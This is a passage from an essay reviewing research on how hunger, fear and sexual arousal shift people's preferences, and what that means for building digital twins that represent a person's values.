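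Cognition and Culture's *'True self' Journal Club* suggests a more charitable interpretation: if you don't know someone's deepest moral convictions, the most rational guess may be that they resemble yours. That guess is reasonable for a stranger in a short story, but a liberal and a conservative who both relied on it would build different digital twins of the same man. A builder also has the person's own answers, and the more answers there are, the less the builder needs to guess.

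This shows that an observer's sense of having found someone's true self is weak evidence, though it doesn't show that people have no true selves. This is a problem for philosophy too. Most readers probably feel that the father's panic on the beach revealed what he values, while a fear of spiders reveals nothing. But they also think it is good to love one's daughter and pointless to fear a harmless spider, and it is hard to tell how much that opinion influences the feeling. Similarly, a builder who admires healthy eating will find it easy to believe that the employee's true self is the one that orders the apple.

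As a precaution, builders can fix the weights before seeing any answers, or ask two people with opposed moral views to choose the authoritative state separately. If the two choose differently, neither choice should count as a discovery about the person. Even if they agree, their choice may reflect social norms they share rather than the person's values.

### Making a decision without a true state

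The usual objection to the plural view is that it doesn't help when someone has to decide. The twin has to order something at five o'clock, and knowing that the employee has two sets of preferences doesn't settle which set it should follow.

A decision needs a rule, but the rule can be sensible without revealing anyone's true values. Infante and colleagues discuss a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient and has only the patient's inconsistent answers to a survey. The doctor may have to adjust those answers to fit a workable model of decision-making, which Infante and colleagues call regularisation. They compare this to an economist's model that gives every job seeker one home address, although some have two and others have none. The economist has to assign addresses but doesn't claim to have discovered where these people really live. In the same way, a builder can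 give the employee's hungry ratings a quarter of the weight and order the apple, as long as the builder admits to choosing that weight.

The choice of rule needn't be arbitrary. In the example, the employee ranks the bar above the nuts in both states, so any reasonable rule should do the same. The builder can also look for an option she would accept in either state, or put off the decision. In his approach to welfare, Sugden respects people's choices without referring to the preferences behind them, and judges by the opportunities people have. For a snack, that could mean bringing the whole tray at five o'clock and letting her choose. The doctor still needs a rule for the unconscious patient, who can't choose.

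If the person has no preference yet, the builder can help her form one. Slovic cites a recommendation that researchers who ask the public to value wetlands or clean air should work "not as archaeologists, carefully uncovering what is there, but as architects", helping people break a decision into parts and think about each one. This is practical advice for unfamiliar choices such as medical treatment, but it gives the helper a lot of influence. Slovic also describes how the philosopher MacLean worries that doctors who inform patients may be constructing their preferences, and thinks they should do so consciously and without dominating them. An interviewer who is building a twin has similar influence, and the person may never notice it.

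The complaint is strongest when a person's preferences in different states conflict over something irreversible. Margo, the woman with dementia who had refused treatment years earlier, either gets the antibiotics or doesn't, so the doctors can't compromise between her earlier and present preferences. The plural view itself doesn't determine what they should do. Its defenders can agree with Dworkin that the doctors should let her die. But if Margo still values her painting and her mysteries, these defenders have to say, unlike Dworkin, that the doctors acted against something she really valued and owed her a better reason than that her present preferences weren't really hers.

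## How far hunger and fullness move preferences

The choice between the four views matters more if a person's state changes many of her preferences. If hunger changes only what people want to eat, a builder can record when the employee last ate, use that for her snack orders and ignore it for everything else. If hunger also changes her patience, generosity, politics and willingness to take risks, nearly every answer she gives depends partly on when she last ate.

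### Snacks, book coupons and charity

March and colleagues compared the same 70 people hungry and fed, expecting hunger to make them less patient, more selfish and less healthy in their food choices. In each session, participants made 190 choices about food, 190 about bookshop coupons and 190 about sharing money with a charity they had picked. They received a food they had chosen and the outcome of one choice from one of the other tasks, so their choices had real consequences.

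Hunger raised the odds by similar amounts in all three tasks, multiplying them by about 1.22 for a tasty choice, 1.21 for an impatient one and 1.19 for a selfish one. Only the effect on food was statistically significant (p = 0.049, just under the usual threshold of 0.05). The 95 percent confidence intervals, worked out from the published standard errors, run from 0.91 to 1.60 for impatience and from 0.85 to 1.67 for selfishness. These results make it unlikely that hunger doubles the odds of an impatient or selfish choice, but they don't rule out a modest effect.

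When March and colleagues used the change in each person's hunger rating instead of just comparing hungry and fed sessions, the contrast between food and the other choices became sharper. But hungry people who chose more tasty food also tended to be less patient about coupons. Perhaps hunger also affects non-food choices in the people it affects most, or perhaps some people like quick pleasures of every kind.

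### How hunger changes a choice of food

To find out how hunger altered the food choices, March and colleagues used a model that treats a decision as a running tally. The tally starts somewhere between two thresholds, one for each option, and moves as the person looks at the options and takes in their good and bad points. The person chooses the option whose threshold the tally reaches first. Hunger could move the starting point, change how much taste counts relative to health, or make people disregard whatever they aren't looking at.

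Suppose someone is looking at pictures of two foods, one tastier and one healthier, and spends equal time on each. Leaving out details that don't affect the direction, the tally moves towards the tastier food at a speed proportional to

*w* × *T* − (1 − *w*) × *h* × *H*

where *T* is how much tastier the one food is, *H* is how much healthier the other is, *w* is the weight on taste, and *h* is how much the health difference still counts when she isn't looking at the nutrition labels. Using the middle of each range that March and colleagues estimated, *w* was about 0.76 when people had eaten and 0.86 when they were hungry, while *h* fell from about 0.78 to 0.13. If a pizza is one point tastier than a salad and the salad is five points healthier, the result is −0.18 after eating, which favours the salad, and +0.77 when hungry, which favours the pizza. The ranges are wide, so these numbers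 are only an illustration.

On the calm view, strong states make people leave out things they care about. The fall in *h* fits this claim, because it means that hungry people hardly considered health unless they were looking at the label. But the rise in *w* means that taste also mattered more to them, which isn't obviously a mistake.

Attention may explain only a minority of hunger's effect on food choice. March and colleagues also report that attention fully accounted for the effect, because hungry people looked longer at tasty food and the remaining effect was no longer significant once they allowed for where people looked. But about 70 percent of the estimated effect remained (0.19 out of 0.27).

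For coupons, the model showed one sign that hunger changed patience. People began each choice leaning slightly towards the larger, later coupon, before considering the particular offer, and hunger reduced this lean. March and colleagues hadn't predicted this. They compared five features of the model in each of the three tasks, and one of those fifteen comparisons could easily show a difference by chance.

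### The case for a spillover to patience

Skrynka and Vincent (2019), in *Hunger increases delay discounting of food and non-food rewards*, found a much clearer effect on patience. They tested 50 people twice, once after ten hours without food and once within two hours of eating. Participants chose between a smaller reward now and a larger one between an hour and a year later. The rewards were chocolate bars, money and music downloads. The music is important because a hungry person might want money sooner to buy food, but music wouldn't relieve their hunger.

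Skrynka and Vincent assumed that a reward *R* after a delay of *D* days has a present value of

*V* = *R* / (1 + *kD*)

where a higher *k* means less patience. The reward loses half its value after 1/*k* days, which they call its half-life. The median half-lives were:

| Reward | After eating | When hungry |
|---|---|---|
| Chocolate bars | 35 days | 3 days |
| Money | 90 days | 40 days |
| Music downloads | 40 days | 12 days |

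With these figures, £20 due in 90 days is worth £10 today to someone who has eaten and about £6 to someone who is hungry. Skrynka and Vincent calculated that hunger's average effect on money and music was about a quarter of its effect on food, measured on a logarithmic scale. The medians in the table imply a larger share, around 40 percent, so the size of the effect on other rewards is uncertain. Skrynka and Vincent also compared six explanations, including that hunger affects only food, that it affects only food and money, and that it affects all rewards equally. The explanation that hunger affects all rewards, but affects those other than food less, fitted the data best by a wide margin.

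Both experiments tested the same people hungry and fed, so the disagreement can't come from comparing different groups. One difference is that Skrynka and Vincent's participants received none of the rewards. People who have fasted for a study about hunger, and are then asked how long they would wait for imaginary money, may guess what the researchers expect. Skrynka and Vincent cite evidence that people are about as patient with imaginary rewards as with real ones, but that doesn't show that hunger affects both equally.

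The fed sessions also differed, in that Skrynka and Vincent's participants had eaten an ordinary meal, while March and colleagues gave theirs a protein shake. March and colleagues suspect that carbohydrates would have had stronger effects, possibly extending to choices unrelated to food.

March and colleagues' test of patience was probably also less sensitive. Skrynka and Vincent's program adjusted each offer based on the person's earlier answers, to find the point at which she valued the two rewards equally. March and colleagues used random pairs, and most people thought the larger coupon was worth the wait. If many of the choices were easy, a small loss of patience would rarely change the answer. This seems the most likely explanation, because their results don't rule out a modest effect, but confirming it would take an experiment with real rewards and adjusted offers.

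Other research suggests that hunger affects patience, but the size of the effect is unsettled. Nettle (2017), in *Does Hunger Contribute to Socioeconomic Gradients in Behavior?*, summarises a meta-analysis, a statistical combination of many studies, in which hungry people were less patient than people who had eaten. However, the meta-analysis included studies that only observed who was hungry as well as experiments. An experiment by de Ridder, Kroese and colleagues (2014), in *Always Gamble on an Empty Stomach*, found that hungry people were more willing to wait for a larger reward. Skrynka and Vincent point out that the hungry group was more patient even about food, which is hard to reconcile with other studies. They suggest that this may be because the hungry and fed groups contained different people.

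### Generosity, and what people believe about it

There is more evidence on generosity, and it points to a very small effect. A German team ran four studies with 795 participants, mostly students. In two laboratory experiments, everyone fasted overnight and half then ate. The other two took place in lectures and outside a university cafeteria, where researchers approached some students on their way in to lunch and others on their way out.

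In the cafeteria study, some students divided €6 with an anonymous person who had no say in the split. Those going in to lunch gave away €2.60 on average, and those coming out gave €2.67. Other students divided ten packs of nuts, which a hungry person could eat, and the amounts again hardly differed (5.2 packs before lunch and 5.4 after).

In all the tasks where the other person couldn't respond, taken together, hungry people were less generous by 0.108 standard deviations, with a 95 percent range from 0.001 to 0.216. This means a randomly chosen fed person would be more generous than a randomly chosen hungry person about 53 percent of the time. In games where the result also depended on what other players did, hungry people cooperated slightly more, but the difference was far from significant.

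Three of the four studies also measured how much weight people give to other people's outcomes when dividing money. This measure is closer to a value than a single gift is, because it combines several decisions. Hungry people scored slightly lower in all three studies, but none of the differences was significant after correction for the number of tests. The last and largest of these studies, with 363 students, found almost no difference.

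In a fifth study, the team told 197 people how much the students leaving lunch had given and offered a reward for correctly guessing how much the hungry students had given. The average guess was €1.96, so people expected hunger to reduce giving by 71 cents, about ten times the actual difference. When asked about hunger in general, 79 percent said it makes people more selfish, and 62 percent said it makes them more selfish personally.

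This belief may have some basis, because students on their way to lunch reported slightly less self-control than those leaving. They seem to have noticed a real change in how they felt, though it didn't lead them to give less. But a builder who asks the employee how hunger affects her could easily record the common belief instead of a fact about her. The belief also adds to the doubts about experiments with imaginary rewards, because participants can answer as they think a hungry person would.

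### Gambles with known and unknown odds

Studies disagree about how hunger affects risk-taking, perhaps partly because they use different kinds of gamble. In *Gambling on an empty stomach*, van Swieten, Bogacz and Manohar (2023) tested 32 people, once after about 14 hours without food and once after a full breakfast. In one task, people saw the chances of winning and losing on a screen, as they might in a survey question about risk. In the other, they chose between symbols and had to learn from experience how many points each one gave. Two symbols gave 65 points on average and two gave 35, and within each pair one symbol was much less predictable than the other.

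Hunger had no detectable effect on which gambles people took when they knew the odds. When they had to learn what each symbol paid, people who had eaten tended to prefer the less predictable of the two high-paying symbols, and hunger weakened this preference. Hunger did not clearly change preferences between the two low-paying symbols. The sample was small, and everyone did the learning task last, so the difference between the tasks may partly reflect how long people had been in the laboratory.

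The card game that de Ridder and colleagues used also requires people to learn from experience. Players draw from four decks, two of which pay more per card but lose money overall because of heavy penalties. Students who hadn't eaten breakfast drew an average of 33 of their last 60 cards from the better decks, compared with 26 for students who had. De Ridder and colleagues concluded that hunger improves complex decisions by making people rely on gut feeling. A simpler possibility is that hunger makes high-paying but unpredictable options less tempting, which would also fit the results with the symbols.

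Neither explanation has much support yet, because only 30 students took part. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests the difference wouldn't have been significant if de Ridder and colleagues hadn't adjusted for body mass. They found a similar result in a second experiment with 50 women, but they increased appetite by asking about snacks, and the two groups were about equally hungry.

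Shabat-Simon, Shuster and colleagues (2018), in *Objective Physiological Measurements but Not Subjective Reports Moderate the Effect of Hunger*, concluded instead that hunger makes people take more risks. Their 46 participants chose between a sure ten shekels and lotteries with known odds, and made similar choices for chocolates, once after a 12-hour fast and once after a fast followed by breakfast. However, neither breakfast nor how hungry participants said they were made a significant difference to how often they gambled.

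The conclusion depends instead on alpha-amylase, an enzyme in saliva that increases after eating. In the hungry session, people with less of it were more willing to take a lottery as its average payout rose. Shabat-Simon and colleagues argue that the enzyme measures hunger better than people's own reports do, because reports can reflect what people think the experimenter wants. But the enzyme levels didn't correlate with reported hunger at all, so they may reflect something other than hunger. It is also odd that the effect was significant for money but not for chocolate, which a hungry person should care about more.

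These studies give little reason to think that hunger changes people's answers to survey questions about risk, which usually state the odds. Shabat-Simon and colleagues also found no detectable effect of hunger on how consistently people chose between lotteries. This counts slightly against dismissing hungry people's answers as confused, although people can be consistent while overlooking something important.

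### Support for social welfare

Political opinions are an interesting test because a passing state shouldn't affect them if they express lasting values. In *Hunger Games*, Aarøe and Petersen (2013) asked 104 students to go without food and drink for four hours, then gave half of them Sprite and half sugar-free Sprite Zero. The students then said how much they agreed with six statements about social welfare.

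Aarøe and Petersen predicted that low blood sugar would increase support for welfare. They reasoned that our ancestors often depended on others for food, so hungry people would have gained from reminding others to share. Students who drank sugar-free Sprite Zero expressed more support than those who drank Sprite, scoring about 0.58 compared with 0.53. The p-value was 0.05 when testing only for an effect in the predicted direction. Testing for an effect in either direction would have given about 0.10, so this is weak evidence of a small change.

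The students also divided 2,000 kroner, about $350, between themselves and an anonymous participant, knowing that two people drawn at random would actually be paid. The drink had no significant effect on how much they gave. Aarøe and Petersen concluded that the extra support for welfare was "cheap talk", intended to make other people share more.

In their analysis, low blood sugar increased support for welfare, and supporters of welfare gave more, but low blood sugar also made people keep more for themselves. The latter effect wasn't quite significant (p = 0.06), so the evidence for a hidden motive is weak. A student can also sincerely favour higher benefits, which everyone pays for through taxes, without wanting to give her own money to another student.

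The experiment may not have concerned hunger either. All the students had gone without food for hours, and a can of Sprite isn't a meal. Shabat-Simon and colleagues note that blood sugar doesn't always measure hunger reliably. Still, the experiment shows why someone building a digital twin needs to distinguish what people say from what they do. If the effect on opinions is real, a twin that learned from survey answers would copy it, even if hunger left the person's generosity unchanged.

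### The parole judges

The best-known claim about hunger and judgment comes from a 2011 study of Israeli parole hearings by Shai Danziger and colleagues. According to a summary by Shabat-Simon and colleagues, the share of rulings in the prisoners' favour fell gradually from about 65 percent to nearly zero before a food break, then returned abruptly to about 65 percent afterwards. If hunger caused this, a prisoner's freedom would depend on when the judges had last eaten.

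Danziger and colleagues knew when the judges took breaks but not how hungry they were, so rest could have had the same effect as food. Critics also objected that the cases didn't come up in random order. Prisoners without a lawyer tended to appear just before a break, and they are less likely to get parole at any time of day. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained when they accounted for whether prisoners had a lawyer, but other differences between early and late cases could still matter.

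Scheduling could also produce the drop in approvals without any change in the judges' attitudes. Decisions to grant a request took longer than refusals. Suppose a refusal takes five minutes and an approval eight, and a judge can often tell from the file which is likely. With six minutes left before lunch, she has time for the refusal but would leave the approval until afterwards. The last cases before lunch would then be mostly refusals, even if she wasn't hungry. The psychologist Andreas Glöckner later used simulations to argue that such planning could account for at least part of the drop.

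The size of the effect is another reason to doubt the study of judges. Students going to lunch gave only seven cents less than students leaving it, so it would be surprising if a few hours without food made judges refuse nearly everyone. The judge study is not good evidence that hunger changes people's sense of justice, though it doesn't rule out a smaller effect.

### Ordinary hunger and starvation

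Almost all of these experiments involved students who had missed a meal or two and knew they could eat soon. Severe hunger may have very different effects. Nettle describes the Minnesota semi-starvation experiment, in which 36 male volunteers ate far too little for 24 weeks. They became restless and irritable, went on impulsive spending sprees, reported violent urges, and sometimes took dangerous risks. The symptoms disappeared once the men were eating properly again, which suggests the hunger had changed their state without permanently changing what they cared about. However, the experiment had no control group, and men who volunteer to starve may not be typical.

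Within an ordinary day, hunger clearly changes people's stated preferences only about food. Hungry people want tastier and more filling food, larger portions and a shorter wait, and they will pay or work more for food. The size of the effect varies a lot between studies. In the Amsterdam snack study, being hungry when ordering multiplied the odds of choosing something unhealthy by two to three, compared with 1.2 in March and colleagues' experiment. This may be because a proper lunch reduces appetite more than a protein shake does, and because March and colleagues showed a nutrition grade beside every food, which the Amsterdam employees didn't have.

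Hunger probably also changes how long people say they would wait for money or music, but by less, and the best evidence comes from hypothetical rewards. Its effects on generosity, choices with known risks and political opinion are tiny, inconsistent or seen only in a single small experiment. A builder therefore has good reason to record when the employee last ate if the twin will order her lunch, some reason if it will manage her savings, and very little if it will answer an opinion poll.

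## How far fear and other strong emotions move preferences

Fear is harder to study than hunger because researchers can ask volunteers to skip breakfast but can't ethically terrify them. Instead, they show people a frightening film clip, ask them to describe something that scares them, or compare anxious people with calmer ones. Most of these studies measure people's willingness to take risks, which is only one of the preferences a digital twin has to represent.

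The fear in these experiments is nearly always incidental, meaning that its cause is unrelated to the decision. For example, a student who watches a horror film before choosing between £5 and a gamble learns nothing from the film about either option. The four views disagree mainly about integral fear, which is caused by the decision itself, such as a patient's fear of the operation her surgeon recommends. Most of the experiments are therefore better evidence about how fear spills over into unrelated decisions than about that disagreement.

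### Why fear and anger might have opposite effects

In 2000 and 2001 the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner proposed that each emotion comes with its own way of appraising a situation, which carries over to other judgments until the original problem has gone. Earlier research had grouped emotions by whether they felt good or bad, which predicted that fear and anger would both make people more pessimistic about risks. Under Lerner and Keltner's theory, the two should have opposite effects. A frightened person is unsure what will happen and feels unable to control it, so an unrelated gamble should look worse. An angry person feels sure about what happened and thinks that people can control events, so the gamble should look better. Happiness also involves certainty and control, so it should have the same effect as anger.

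One test gave students a well-known problem about a disease expected to kill 600 people. They chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and one that had a one in three chance of saving everyone and would otherwise save nobody. Students who were generally fearful tended to choose the certain programme, while students prone to anger were more willing to gamble.

*Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments* (Lu, Efendic and Feldman, 2025) repeated three of the original studies with 780 Americans online. People prone to anger were again more willing to gamble in the disease problem, but fearful people were not noticeably more cautious. Both correlations with risk-taking were small, at 0.10 for anger and −0.03 for fear.

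The results were closer to the theory when people estimated their own chances of various good and bad events. Fearful people were less optimistic, and angry people were more optimistic once Lu and colleagues had adjusted for fear and happiness. Without that adjustment, people prone to anger were slightly less optimistic (a correlation of −0.15), because they also tended to be fearful and unhappy. The adjusted result is a fair test of the theory, but it describes angry people who are no more fearful or unhappy than anyone else, and few angry people fit that description. The theory also groups hope with fear, because hopeful people are uncertain too, but hopeful people were clearly more optimistic.

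All of this concerns people's usual temperament. Lerner and Keltner's fourth study made people angry or afraid, which could show that the emotion itself caused the difference, but Lu and colleagues didn't repeat it. *Revisiting the Effects of Anger on Risk Taking* (2017) cites another experiment of this kind, by Kugler, Connolly and Ordóñez, in which the stakes were real and angry people gambled more than frightened people. But the same researchers found the opposite when the outcome depended on another participant instead of a lottery, perhaps because anger also makes people less willing to trust each other.

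Comparing angry people with frightened ones also can't show which emotion caused the difference between them. *Emotions and financial risk-taking in the lab* (2023) combined 114 results from 26 articles and found that fear made people slightly more cautious with money, while anger, sadness and happiness had no effect on average. If so, fear may account for most of the difference.

### The average effect of fear and a large null result

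The broadest summary of research on fear is *The influence of fear on risk taking* (Wake, Wormwood and Satpute, 2020). It combined 136 results from 9,544 people and found an average correlation of 0.22 between fear and caution. If half of a group were afraid and half were calm, a correlation of this size would mean that a randomly chosen frightened person was more cautious than a randomly chosen calm one about 62 percent of the time. The equivalent figure for hunger and generosity was 53 percent, where 50 would mean no effect.

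The average combines results from people with anxiety disorders, questionnaires about how anxious people usually are, and experiments that induced fear. Wake and colleagues counted estimates of risk as well as choices, so a person who thought a car accident more likely would count as more cautious even if she drove the same way as before. The individual correlations ranged from −0.52, where fear went with more risk-taking, to 0.84.

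| Kind of result | Number of results | Average correlation with caution |
|---|---|---|
| People with anxiety disorders compared with others | 19 | 0.33 |
| Usual level of fear in other people | 65 | 0.16 |
| Fear induced by the researchers | 52 | 0.15 |
| Fear induced by a video clip (included in the row above) | 6 | 0.08 |

The first two rows compare different people, so they can't show how one person's preferences change when she becomes afraid. An anxious person may have been cautious all her life, for reasons that also made her anxious. Only the experiments that induced fear provide direct evidence about changes of state, and their average is about a third lower than the headline figure.

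*Incidental emotions and financial risk-taking* (June 2026) reports a much larger experiment. The researchers recruited 7,000 people online and published a detailed analysis plan in advance. Some participants watched film clips chosen to make them calm, happy, sad, or fearful and anxious, or to produce a mixture of sadness, anger and disgust. They then made choices about risk for real money, as did a control group who saw no clip. None of the clips had a significant effect on risk-taking compared with the control group, although ratings from a separate group showed that the clips had large effects on the intended emotions.

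A sample this large can rule out quite small effects. If each group had about a thousand people, the margin of error on a difference between two groups would be roughly 0.09 standard deviations. The average effect in the table corresponds to about 0.30 standard deviations for induced fear and about 0.16 for video clips. The experiment would almost certainly have detected an effect as large as the one for fear, and very probably one as large as the one for video clips.

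Together, the two studies make it unlikely that a few minutes of unrelated fear from a film substantially changes the gambles people take for modest sums. They don't show that fear has no effect on risk-taking. In the 2026 experiment, one group rated their emotions and another gambled, because naming an emotion can weaken it. The gamblers' fear may therefore have faded unnoticed before they chose. More importantly, a participant who is scared by a film on her laptop knows she is in no danger.

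The earlier average may also be too high because small experiments that find no effect often go unpublished. Wake and colleagues found little sign of this. They mainly checked whether the significant results clustered just below the usual threshold, and found that they didn't. That is good evidence that some of the effects are real, but it can't show how many null results are missing.

### Money, mixed emotions and anxious people

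Real money probably doesn't explain the disagreement. Wake and colleagues found larger effects in decisions with real rewards (0.31) than in hypothetical ones (0.14), and the 2026 experiment paid people. A 2022 meta-analysis of 28 experiments on incidental emotions found no sign that money changed the effect. It found that different emotions had different effects, partly in line with Lerner and Keltner's account, but many of the experiments were small.

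Another possibility is that film clips are too artificial. Masters, Lloyd and Starmer (2025), in *Do emotional carryover effects carry over?*, showed each of 186 students one of three videos: a documentary about the Great Barrier Reef, a tense scene from *The Shining*, or real news reports about "mad cow disease", which can cause a fatal brain disease in people who eat infected beef. The students then said how much guaranteed money they would accept instead of a 50 percent chance of winning £12. On average, those who had seen *The Shining* wanted 16p less than those who had seen the reef, a difference well within the range of chance. Those who had seen the news wanted 48p less, which still wasn't significant by the usual standard. When the students didn't know the odds, the effect of the news was larger, at 59p, and significant.

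The news reports affected only the men, who valued the gamble 91p lower than men who had watched the documentary. There were only about thirty men in each group, so the finding needs repeating before anyone relies on it. Masters and colleagues measured a wide range of emotions, and their figures don't suggest that fear was responsible. *The Shining* raised reported fear more than twice as much as the news did but had less effect on the gambles. Among the men who saw it, those who became more afraid didn't value the gamble any less. Becoming less calm and relaxed predicted their caution better, although Masters and colleagues describe this part of their analysis as exploratory.

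Wake and colleagues found something similar when they compared studies. Across 53 comparisons, the amount of fear produced was almost unrelated to the size of the effect on caution (a correlation of 0.11, which was not significant). If fear itself makes people cautious, the studies that produced the most fear should have found the biggest effects. Either the effect doesn't grow steadily with fear, or something that often accompanies fear causes part of it.

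Studies of stronger threats don't give a clear answer either. In *Relief from incidental fear evokes exuberant risk taking*, participants gambled while expecting a real electric shock, and the researchers found no clear drop in risk-taking. People took more risks when the threat was lifted. *Chasing emotional losses* reports that people who felt worse chose riskier options than people who felt better, and that individuals chose riskier options when they felt worse than they did at other times. Its explanation is that a big win can cheer people up. The study concerned bad feelings in general, so it doesn't test fear directly, but it suggests why an unpleasant state might sometimes lead people to take more risks.

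For anxious people, the effect depends a great deal on how researchers measure risk-taking. Hurd, Price and De Jesus (2024), in *Trait Anxiety and Domain-Specific Risk Taking*, combined ten samples of people who filled in a standard questionnaire about the risks they would take. The overall correlation with anxiety was only −0.04, though a little stronger for social risks (−0.15). *Fear From Afar, Not So Risky After All* found that fearful people could be either more or less willing to take risks, depending on how far they mentally stepped back from a situation. But its discussion reports this pattern in opposite directions for the first two studies while calling the second a replication, so the direction of the effect is unclear. A builder who knows only that someone is generally anxious can therefore predict very little about how she will answer survey questions about risk.

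### Fear with a real cause

Integral fear has a stronger effect than incidental fear. Ferrer and Ellis (2021), in *Preliminary evidence for differential effects of integral and incidental emotions*, compared the two kinds of emotion in eight experiments with 5,336 people. They induced fear or anger about one threat, then asked some people about that threat and others about an unrelated one. The emotion was equally strong in both groups, but it had a larger effect on judgments about the threat it was about.

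Anger lowered people's estimates of unrelated risks but raised their estimates of the risk that had made them angry. Someone furious with a water company over contamination might worry more about her tap water and less about her drive to work. These results cover judgments of risk and stated intentions, not actual choices, but they are a good reason not to infer how fear of surgery affects a patient from experiments with horror films.

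*Violence and Risk Preference* (Callen, Isaqzadeh and colleagues, 2014) analyses the answers of 1,127 civilians to questions placed in a December 2010 survey of Afghan provincial centres. The researchers used military records of when and where insurgents attacked to identify who lived near violence. They also asked a randomly chosen part of the sample to recall a frightening experience before answering.

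The survey measured how much extra people value certainty. Suppose a woman thinks that 150 afghanis for sure is as good as a 60 percent chance of 450 afghanis. If 450 is worth 1 to her and nothing is worth 0, then 150 is worth 0.6. On the standard theory of choice, an even chance of 150 or 450 should then be worth

0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.8

and she should exchange it only for at least an 80 percent chance of 450. If she would accept a 70 percent chance, the 150 afghanis are apparently worth only 0.4 to her when they are uncertain. Callen and colleagues call the difference, here 0.2, the certainty premium.

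Recalling a frightening experience increased this premium, but only among people who had been exposed to violence. Exposure alone was only weakly related to people's answers. Callen and colleagues concluded that violence had changed how people respond to reminders of fear more than their underlying attitude to risk. If so, two people could give identical answers in a calm interview but very different ones when frightened, and a twin built from the calm interview would not reproduce the difference.

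The gambles were hypothetical, however, and the measure is open to doubt. Vieider (2018), in a comment also called *Violence and Risk Preference*, argued that careless answers can look like a preference for certainty. Someone who picks a row at random from a list running from 10 to 100 percent will name 55 percent on average in both tasks. That makes the 150 afghanis worth 0.55 when certain and 0.1 when uncertain, a large premium for certainty from someone who expressed no preference. When Vieider used new lists designed to separate the two explanations, the results favoured random choice. Fearful memories may therefore have made some people answer less carefully rather than value certainty more.

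Luigi Guiso, Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales surveyed the same investors before and after a frightening event, the financial crisis. They questioned clients of an Italian bank in 2007 and again in 2009. The clients had become much more averse to risk, including those who had lost no money. One question was about a hypothetical gamble with stated odds, so greater pessimism about the stock market can't fully explain the change.

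To test whether fear could have this effect, Guiso and colleagues showed some students a torture scene from a horror film. These students valued a gamble 27 percent lower than students who hadn't seen it, equivalent to £3.65 instead of £5. This is hard to reconcile with the 2026 experiment. The scene may have been more upsetting than the clips in that experiment, but Guiso and colleagues had a far smaller sample, so the 2026 experiment deserves more weight on how films affect preferences.

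The survey of investors is more persuasive than the film, because the same people changed their answers after a real crisis. But two years and a recession separated the interviews, and a client who might lose her job had good reason to avoid further risks even when she wasn't feeling afraid. Market events may also cause emotions. In *Emotions and market activity*, Gotsman, Noussair and Qu used virtual reality videos to induce emotions in people trading in laboratory markets. The videos didn't affect prices, but market activity strongly affected how people felt afterwards.

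Real worry doesn't always make people choose the safe option. *The impact of pandemic-related worry on cognitive functioning and risk-taking* (da Silva Castanheira, Sharp and Otto, 2021) describes a study of 1,517 Americans between April and June 2020. People who were more worried about the pandemic processed information more slowly, but their gambles depended more on the stated odds. If they responded to good odds as well as bad ones, it would be misleading to call them cautious. The study can't show that worry caused either difference, but it is evidence against assuming that frightened people's answers are mere confusion.

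### Sexual arousal and moral attitudes

A small experiment on sexual arousal comes closer to testing whether a strong state changes moral attitudes. In 2006 Dan Ariely and George Loewenstein reported on 35 male students who answered questions, some while sexually aroused. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average willingness to keep trying to have sex after a date said no was 20 among unaroused students and 45 among aroused ones. Aroused students were also more willing to lie to get sex and less willing to use a condom.

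These differences are large, but 35 people are too few to measure them precisely, and students who had agreed to answer while aroused may have felt freer to admit things. In 2014 Roland Imhoff and Alexander Schmidt found that arousal also lowered inhibitions in both men and women, but mainly about sex. As with hunger and food, the effect seems strongest on choices related to the state.

The questions also asked what the students would do, not what they thought was right. A student who said he might keep trying could have stopped caring about consent, or he could have cared as much as before but expected to act on his desire anyway. Only the first would be a change in values. In either case, someone building a twin to predict his behaviour would need to know the answer he gave while aroused, but a twin that presented it as his moral opinion might badly misrepresent him.

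### Whether risk tolerance is a value

Risk tolerance is usually a means to what someone values, or a result of it, and seldom a value in its own right. Economists often represent it with a formula such as

*u*(*x*) = *x*^*a*

where *u*(*x*) is the worth of an amount of money *x* to the person. If *a* is 1, an even chance of £12 or nothing is worth £6 to her. If *a* is 0.5, it is worth only £3. Nobody lives by a value of *a*. It describes how quickly extra money loses its worth to her, which depends on what she wants the money for. A mother who is saving for her daughter's treatment may refuse every gamble until she has enough and then happily buy a lottery ticket.

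There are exceptions. A mountaineer may value danger for its own sake, and a man whose father gambled away the family home may see never betting as part of who he is. If a horror film led that man to bet, it would have moved him away from something he values. For most people, a 50p change in the price of a gamble doesn't conflict with anything they value in this way.

Fear can also affect risky choices without changing how someone values the outcomes. Suppose a woman plans to leave her job to open a bakery, then gets frightened and stays. She may now think the bakery is more likely to fail, which is a change of belief. She may think the odds are the same but find the possibility of losing her savings harder to bear, which is a change of preference. Or she may have stopped caring about being her own boss, which is a change in what she values. The experiments on fear mostly measure the first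 two, and Wake and colleagues' main result combines them. Even a large effect on risk-taking would therefore be weak evidence that fear changes what people value.

A calm adviser would correct the first change if the new odds were wrong, but the second is harder to call a mistake, because she may be the one who has to live with the loss. If the builder of her digital twin records only that she turned down the bakery, the record won't show which change led to her decision. The builder should also ask how likely she thinks the bakery is to fail, what she could bear to lose, and whether she still wants to work for herself.

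## Whether a person in one state can judge for themselves in another

Most of the evidence suggests that people know which way a state will move their preferences but misjudge how far. The woman who was too frightened to open a bakery could describe her fear to an interviewer on a calm afternoon, and the employee could describe her hunger after lunch, but both might misjudge how much those states changed what they wanted. If people predicted this well, the builder of a digital twin could interview each person once, in any state, and ask about the others.

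### The projection bias model

Loewenstein and colleagues expressed this error, projection bias, as a formula. Someone in one state who tries to predict what an option will be worth to her in another arrives at

predicted utility = (1 − *a*) × utility in the future state + *a* × utility in the present state

where *a* is between 0 and 1. If *a* is 0, she predicts perfectly. If *a* is 1, she expects her tastes to stay exactly as they are now.

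Suppose a snack is worth 10 to the employee when she is hungry and 4 when she is full, and *a* is 0.5. When she is hungry and choosing for a time when she will be full, she values the snack at 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 7. When she is full and choosing for a time when she will be hungry, she also values it at 7. If the snack costs 6, she will order it while hungry, although it will be worth only 4 to her when it comes. If it costs 8, she will turn it down while full, although it would be worth 10 to her once she is hungry.

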